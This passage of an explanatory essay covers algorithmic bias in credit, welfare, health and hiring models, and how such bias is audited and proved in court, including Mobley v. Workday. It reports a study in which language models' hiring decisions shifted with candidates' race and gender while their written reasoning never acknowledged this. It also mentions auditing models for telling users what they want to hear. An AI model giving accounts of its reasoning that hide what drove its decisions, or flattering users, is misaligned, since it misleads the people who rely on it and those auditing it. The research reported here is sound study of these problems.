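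The model predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, so it would have passed Northpointe's kind of test. A black patient who asked why her score was low could have received a faithful explanation, that her expected costs were low, but she would have had no way of knowing that a white patient with the same costs was probably healthier. The researchers estimated that removing the gap would have raised the black share of automatically referred patients from 18% to 47%. When they worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

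They found the problem by learning what the model was predicting and comparing that with a better measure of need. For Ana's lender, the equivalent question is what it counts as a default. If the lender counts a late instalment as a default, and people in B pay late more often because their wages arrive irregularly, the model will underrate them even if they repay every euro.

### A secret welfare model and a readable one

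Two Dutch cities used models to decide whose welfare claims to investigate for fraud, and journalists were able to study both in unusual detail.

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people who received benefits. The city suspended it after the local audit office criticised it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and the data behind it, and reported on them with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch, family situation and caseworkers' impressions of a person. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations.

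The reporters reran the model, changing one characteristic at a time, and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Speaking poor Dutch is an obvious proxy for a migrant background, so the model could single out migrants without using ethnicity.

Some of the faults came from how the city prepared the data. The records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so the model learned to detect both. The city also replaced some of the caseworkers' written comments with a mark showing only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism could count the same. A person under investigation would have been unlikely to guess this from an explanation of her own score, and reporters who could only submit test cases would have struggled to find it.

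Even full access left some questions unanswered, because the training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had looked harder at some groups, the records would contain more of those groups' mistakes, and nobody could tell from the data how often other people made the same mistakes.

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, traces the history of Smart Check, the city's model for scoring new benefit applications. The city chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model whose curves anyone can inspect. Smart Check used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's standard for comparing groups was that the burden of wrongful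 investigations should fall evenly on them.

The first version failed the city's own test because it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reweighted the past cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

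An official could have used the curves to explain any single flag from Smart Check. But the curves couldn't predict how wrongful flags would be distributed among the people who applied during the pilot, for the same reason that Ana's formula doesn't reveal the gap between A and B. The pilot was short, so chance may account for part of the reversal. Still, the city learned that its model was unfair by the city's own standard only because it had recorded group membership and kept counting wrongful flags after the correction.

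### What an auditor gains from seeing inside

No single person's explanation revealed the pattern in any of these cases, but the investigators had very different kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds.

| Access | What an auditor can do | At Ana's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Run thousands of applications with different postcodes |
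| Grey-box | See some internal information as well | Also see the exact estimate behind each approval or refusal |
| White-box | Inspect and alter everything inside the model | Read every tree in the forest |
| Outside-the-box | See training data, documents, code and the developer's own tests | Learn who compiled the postcode list and what counts as a default |

ProPublica had less than black-box access, and the reporters in Rotterdam had the last two kinds. Apart from the health records, Obermeyer and colleagues most needed to know that the model predicted costs, which is outside-the-box information.

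Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. They give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Test conversations can only supply examples of the model's behavior. If no method could tell from the model's internal activity which group a user belonged to, that would be stronger evidence that it treated both groups alike.

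*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. With this access, an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly, and the results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice. The method also works on any type of model.

There is a strong argument that an auditor can detect a gap in approval rates without looking inside the model. The complaint is about the lender's decisions, and an auditor who has every application from the past year can rerun them all without worrying about inputs that no applicant would submit. White-box access would then mainly help locate the cause. Outside-the-box access may be more useful, since even reading every tree in the forest would not show how the lender defined a default. The case for looking inside is much stronger for language models, because an applicant can write anything in a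 covering letter and no set of tests will cover it all.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their own tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already handle confidential data under contracts and professional rules.

### Finding and reducing bias in language models

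In earlier work, simply instructing language models not to discriminate seemed to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from the information technology sector, with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The instruction worked in the simple version of the task. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates.

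Where models gave reasons, the researchers searched for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal changed the decision. None of that reasoning acknowledged the signal's effect. Removing names from the CVs would not have been enough to prevent the bias, because some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically black college.

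To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations. They averaged these lists of numbers for texts about two groups, such as men and women, and took the direction from one average to the other. If u is that direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replaced each list v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose texts about men average 4 along this direction and texts about women average 10. The formula moves every text to the midpoint, 7, and leaves everything else in the list unchanged. The model then has much less information it can use to separate the groups.

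This brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions using unrelated, artificial texts. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers had needed only pairs of CVs to find the bias, but this method requires access to the activations, so they could use it only on open-weight models.

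Later studies suggest that the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either favoured black candidates, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. However, the study used one fixed prompt with the models' reasoning switched off, and Karvonen and Marks had found that models which passed a simple test could fail a more realistic one. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese CVs, and it persisted when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender.

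A test that covers only race and gender also misses bias against other groups, such as disabled people. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined 29 models across 177 occupations. After post-training, the stage at which developers adapt models to instructions and social norms, the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often. The researchers compared ten of these models with versions from before post-training and showed that this stage had caused most of each effect.

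Researchers could then look for a cause of the bias in the Olmo 3 model family, because its developer publishes the training data. In the safety portion of that data, texts arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than such texts about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. Post-training had shifted the model's internal signals for gender and race towards hiring, but had shifted the signal for disability slightly against it by the final layer. The imbalance in the data is only a plausible cause until someone retrains a model on more balanced data, but outsiders could not have identified it without access to the training data.

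Inspecting a model's internals can also reveal differences between groups that don't affect its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, identified a direction in three small open models that tracked how expert a person seemed. In one model, shifting the activations along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 25%. Candidates' positions along the direction varied by race and gender, yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller interpret this as a hidden bias that might affect decisions in other circumstances. In one of the three models, however, rejected candidates often seemed more expert than accepted ones by this measure, so it doesn't mean the same thing in every model. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*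 (2026) likewise warns that a model may detect someone's demographic group without that affecting its recommendation. An auditor who found such a signal in a lender's model would have reason to run more tests but would not yet have a case against the lender.

Residents can at least read a postcode list and object to it, but lending models may also respond to proxies that nobody thought to list. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when the applicant appeared proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. Neither is strong evidence of whether someone will repay, and favoring either could disadvantage immigrants.

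### The case for public scrutiny

Ana could do little with any of these findings on her own. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that the usual remedies even make people more dependent. A counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want, but they have to take it on trust, and whoever selects it gains influence over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or seek treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, and they could not judge whether the advice made sense. Publishing the model's workings mostly helps experts, who often come from the companies that build such systems. Everyone else depends on what those experts choose to report.

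Pamuk proposes that governments give a system-level justification instead. Officials would explain in public why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, which errors they preferred to risk, and how the system distributes benefits and burdens. At Ana's lender, the justification would include the 66% and 46% figures.

In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. From an explanation of her own grade, such a student might have learned that she needed a higher ranking at school. In Pamuk's account, people protested because they learned how the government's wish to limit grade inflation had led to rules that favoured private schools. Two senior officials lost their posts, although the algorithm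 was legal.

The example makes the proposal look a little better than it is. The students received their results on the same day and already had their teachers' predictions to compare them with. Borrowers are refused at different times over many months and seldom know one another, so they depend far more on someone publishing the figures. Pamuk's argument is also about governments, and a private lender doesn't answer to voters.

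A screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what openness can achieve without such a justification. The tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county shared much of its data and methods and invited outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned study found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which staff had reduced by overruling it. Pamuk objects that this remained a dispute among academics, because officials never explained their choices in a forum accessible to the affected families. As with COMPAS, more data would not necessarily have ended the dispute, since somebody still had to say which disparity mattered.

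Amsterdam came closer to what Pamuk wants. Before the pilot, the city consulted a council that included people on benefits. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all, even if the errors were spread evenly across groups. The city went ahead anyway, and the council had no power to stop the project. Pamuk accepts that a justification achieves little unless people can also impose consequences on officials.

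Standards set by politics carry a further risk for a group like B. Most voters live outside the listed postcodes, and they might decide that cheaper loans for themselves are worth the gap between the two approval rates. Pamuk presents political scrutiny as a supplement to court challenges over rights, and Ana's neighbours may need the courts when the public has seen the gap and accepted it.

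## How systemic bias is proved in court

If Ana's neighbours sued over the postcode list, they would have to decide which kind of discrimination to allege. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. The rough equivalents in American law are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

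### What a claimant has to prove

A European claimant who alleges direct discrimination doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Finnish borrower could point to gender and mother tongue among the inputs to his score. In the United States, a claimant who alleges disparate treatment generally has to prove intent, and a model's internals are weaker evidence of intent. They might show that the model had learned to favour certain colleges, and so certain ethnic groups, but not that the employer knew.

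A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), in a case against the software company Workday, lists what the claimant must show: a significant disparity between groups, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them. The employer can then defend the practice. In race and sex cases, it has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would work as well and do less harm. In age cases, the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. In the EU, the deployer has to show that its rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

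| What Ana's neighbours would have to show | Visible internals | Readable reasons | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: ethnicity changed the decision | Help if ethnicity is an input | Help if they are true | Support the claim |
| Indirect: which rule is at issue | Help | Help | Rarely help |
| Indirect: group B does worse | No help | No help | Essential |
| Indirect: the rule causes the gap | Help to find the cause | Little help | Essential |
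| Indirect: the lender's justification fails | Help to build an alternative | Show what to dispute | Show what the alternative would cost |

To prove causation, an expert with a working copy of the model could rerun all 2,000 applications without the ten-point deduction and show that the gap disappears.

The lender would then argue that the list predicts defaults. If the expert could build an equally accurate model without the list, the lender would struggle to show that the list was necessary. Predictive multiplicity gave Ana only a weak argument about her own refusal, but it would give the neighbours a strong one, because they don't have to prove which model is right about any particular person.

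Postcodes can make it difficult even to choose between a direct and an indirect discrimination claim. In *CHEZ* (2015), the CJEU considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at less than two metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The Court told the Bulgarian judges that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and could otherwise be indirect. The complainant, who ran a shop in the district, was not Roma, but the Court let her rely on the rules. Ana could therefore object to the list whatever her ethnicity. Whether she had a direct claim would depend on why somebody compiled the list, and the evidence for that would be in the lender's records, not its formula.

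### When only the employer knows the rule

In European discrimination cases, the claimant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the burden of proof then moves to the other side. This rule does little to help a claimant whose opponent holds all the facts. The CJEU eased that problem in two cases decided long before today's models existed.

The first is the European Court of Justice's *Asunto 109/88* (1989), usually known as *Danfoss* after the Danish employer. Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Staff could not tell how Danfoss calculated the supplements. Their union produced figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across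 a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory.

Under this reasoning, Ana's neighbours could start with the approval rates of 66% and 46% and would not have to identify the postcode list. The lender would have to disclose its formula to defend itself. *Danfoss* was about equal pay, so the neighbours would need a court to extend it to credit. They would also need the approval rates, which are harder for them to get than wage data is for a union.

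Galina Meister, a Russian engineer born in 1961, had no figures to support her claim of discrimination. She applied twice to a German company that was looking for an experienced software developer, and both times it rejected her without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person who got the job. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave her no right to see it. But the court said a German court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company had not disputed her qualifications, and national law could allow statistics as evidence.

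Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected Meister's claim the following year, so silence may be weak evidence on its own. A deployer can also easily avoid appearing silent. If Ana's lender sends her a clear and true letter about her income, it has not refused her all information, even though the letter is useless for a group claim. The GDPR now gives people more access to information about decisions made about them than Meister had, but still no access to other applicants' files.

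### The comparisons that automated systems remove

Meister at least knew that the company had advertised the job again. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that automated systems deprive people of the comparisons that lead them to suspect discrimination. People usually notice discrimination because they hear a remark, see who got the job or compare wages with a colleague. Someone who is never shown an online job advert doesn't know that she missed it, and a borrower who gets a loan at 9% may not find out that others pay 6%. Algorithms can also sort people into groups that match no protected characteristic, so a judge may not know whom to compare with whom.

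*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes nearly the opposite argument. With the right records, discrimination should be easier to prove against a model than against a person, because an expert can rerun a model on a thousand altered CVs and nobody can do that with a manager's judgement. The two arguments are compatible, since the first is about applicants, who have only their own results, and the second is about an expert who already has the model and the files.

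Wachter and colleagues don't want developers to build one fixed definition of fairness into their systems, because European judges decide case by case what to compare and how large a gap matters. They suggest that deployers give judges a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. A group is at a disadvantage on this measure if its share of refusals is larger than its share of approvals. At Ana's lender, group B accounts for 61% of refusals and 41% of approvals. The deployer then repeats the calculation among people who share a relevant characteristic. Among applicants from listed postcodes, B accounts for 86% of refusals and 86% of approvals, so the disparity disappears. The neighbours would present the first pair of figures, and the lender would present the second. A judge would still have to decide whether living in a listed postcode is a legitimate reason to treat people differently.

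### Suing the company that sells the model

The best-known test of such claims is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in California. He said that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

Workday answered that it was a software supplier and made no hiring decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, records that the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency. She let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given its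 tools the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Workday would not be liable for merely carrying out an employer's instructions, which Lin compared to an employer sorting applicants by age in a spreadsheet.

Mobley got this far without knowing how the tools worked. Some rejections had arrived outside business hours, one within an hour of his application, and Lin thought their number and timing made automatic rejection plausible. But that evidence would not be enough to prove discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, and the results were independent, someone who sent 100 would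 have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Among a million such people, almost 400 would get none, whatever their race or age.

Other applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older people is a question common to all of them, even if their qualifications differ. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard, and the ruling's immediate effect was to let them notify others who might join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

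Two rulings in 2026 let most of the case proceed. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin held in March that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, so the age claim could still fail on appeal regardless of the evidence. In June she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes a supplier directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable. The June ruling also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for disability.

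In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer makes its own decisions, that two different companies built the three features at issue, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin has not ruled on either request, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

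### What the applicants know and what they still need

The plaintiffs have learned what the tools are for, but little about how they affect different groups. Workday has said that its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from a job advert and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. These descriptions don't show whether older people get lower ratings.

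| What the applicants need | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Which employers use Workday | Workday supplied a customer list in October 2025 |
| Each applicant's rating | A judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data |
| Applicants' ages | According to Workday, the data produced so far contain none |
| Workday's own bias tests | A judge ruled them confidential |
| Figures on Workday's own workforce | A judge ordered Workday to produce them |

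Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of such tests for the same reason. Workday could also say publicly that it tests for bias without having to disclose the results. The ruling leaves the plaintiffs without what may be the most direct evidence about the tools, and it lets a company learn of a disparity without telling those affected.

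In 2025, Lin expected that Workday could probably get the applicant data, because its contracts let it do so under a court order. But CDF Labor Law (2026) points out that the contracts also give customers ownership of their data, and Beeler held that Workday did not control the data in the legal sense. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask the employers, some of which have told them to ask Workday.

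Even with the ratings, the plaintiffs would have to work out which applicants were over 40. Lin suggested using graduation years, which could help to prove harm to older applicants but might also have been a proxy that caused it. The workforce figures won't help, because the standard federal reports record race and sex but not age. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation.

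Workday also argues that its accusers describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. Rejections alone therefore prove little. As a better test, an expert could compare how older and younger applicants fared at an employer before and after it switched a feature on, which would require the employer's records. An expert could also run the tools on pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation year, which would require a working copy of the tools.

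Some of the plaintiffs' difficulties were their lawyers' fault. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had had the customer list since October but had not subpoenaed any employers. She postponed their deadline but questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

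### A fraud system that nobody outside could check

A claim based on human rights can succeed without any figures on group disparities. SyRI, a Dutch government system, could combine 17 categories of data from different public bodies to flag people for possible investigation for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government did not tell people when the system flagged them, and it kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour.

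Civil liberties groups, later joined by the trade union federation FNV, challenged the legislation behind SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had a legitimate aim, but the legislation lacked the transparency and safeguards needed to justify the intrusion. The judges could not settle a dispute about what kind of system SyRI was, because the government had not given them enough information to check its account.

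The court also noted that the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. It saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the government had addressed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The claimants in The Hague therefore won without showing a gap in outcomes between groups, whereas the union in *Danfoss* had to show a pay gap before the opacity of the pay system became a problem for the employer.

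Ana could not easily use this argument, because Article 8 mainly binds the state and her lender is a private company. Even for public bodies, the judgment was narrow, because it struck down only the legislation behind one system. Rotterdam went on ranking its benefit recipients with its own model until 2021.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) used to help people in Mobley's position. It had backed his case, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month.

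The order did not repeal any statute, so private lawsuits can continue. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, has supported the plaintiffs' age claim, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Lin still found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive when she ruled in March 2026 that the age law protects applicants. But private plaintiffs have lost an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

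Credit law is heading the same way. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Bureau reads the Act as forbidding only intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking factor as a proxy. Under that reading, the two approval rates would no longer be enough, and Ana's neighbours would have to show that the lender chose the postcode list to disadvantage group B. The lender's emails about the list could matter more than its formula. A court could still disagree with the Bureau, because American judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

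Several states have moved in the other direction. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect, and that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves by blaming an automated tool. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which may be the most useful rule for claimants because statistical evidence depends on these records. Colorado's position is less settled, as the legislature replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the main duties took effect.

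### Who should bring these cases

The evidence problems in *Mobley* are a strong argument for leaving systemic claims to regulators and representative bodies. The Finnish ombudsman could investigate the lender's scoring, which the borrower could not do himself. A public body may also be able to bring a case without an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, and the CJEU held that this could be direct discrimination although nobody had come forward as a rejected applicant. This matters for automated decisions because the people affected may never suspect discrimination. Since June 2026, EU member states have had to give their equality bodies minimum powers to investigate and to take part in court proceedings.

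Unions and associations can pool what their members know, as the Danish union did with wages, though they don't have a regulator's powers. They can also afford experts and keep a case going for years. The lawyers' delays in *Mobley* show what can happen when thousands of people depend on a small legal team.

Regulators may be unwilling or unable to act. The EEOC changed course after a presidential order. New York City has required annual independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Mills reports that a state audit found enforcement ineffective, with misdirected complaints and superficial checks. Regulators also choose which cases to pursue, and may not prioritise one that affects residents of a few postcodes. If the EEOC had been the only party able to sue Workday, the age claim would probably have ended in 2025.

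Regulators are most needed to gather the evidence, which they can do without having sole control over who can sue. A regulator could require lenders to report approval rates by group each year and publish the results. If a court applied *Danfoss* to credit, Ana's neighbours could take the published approval rates of 66% and 46% to a judge themselves, and the lender would have to explain the gap.
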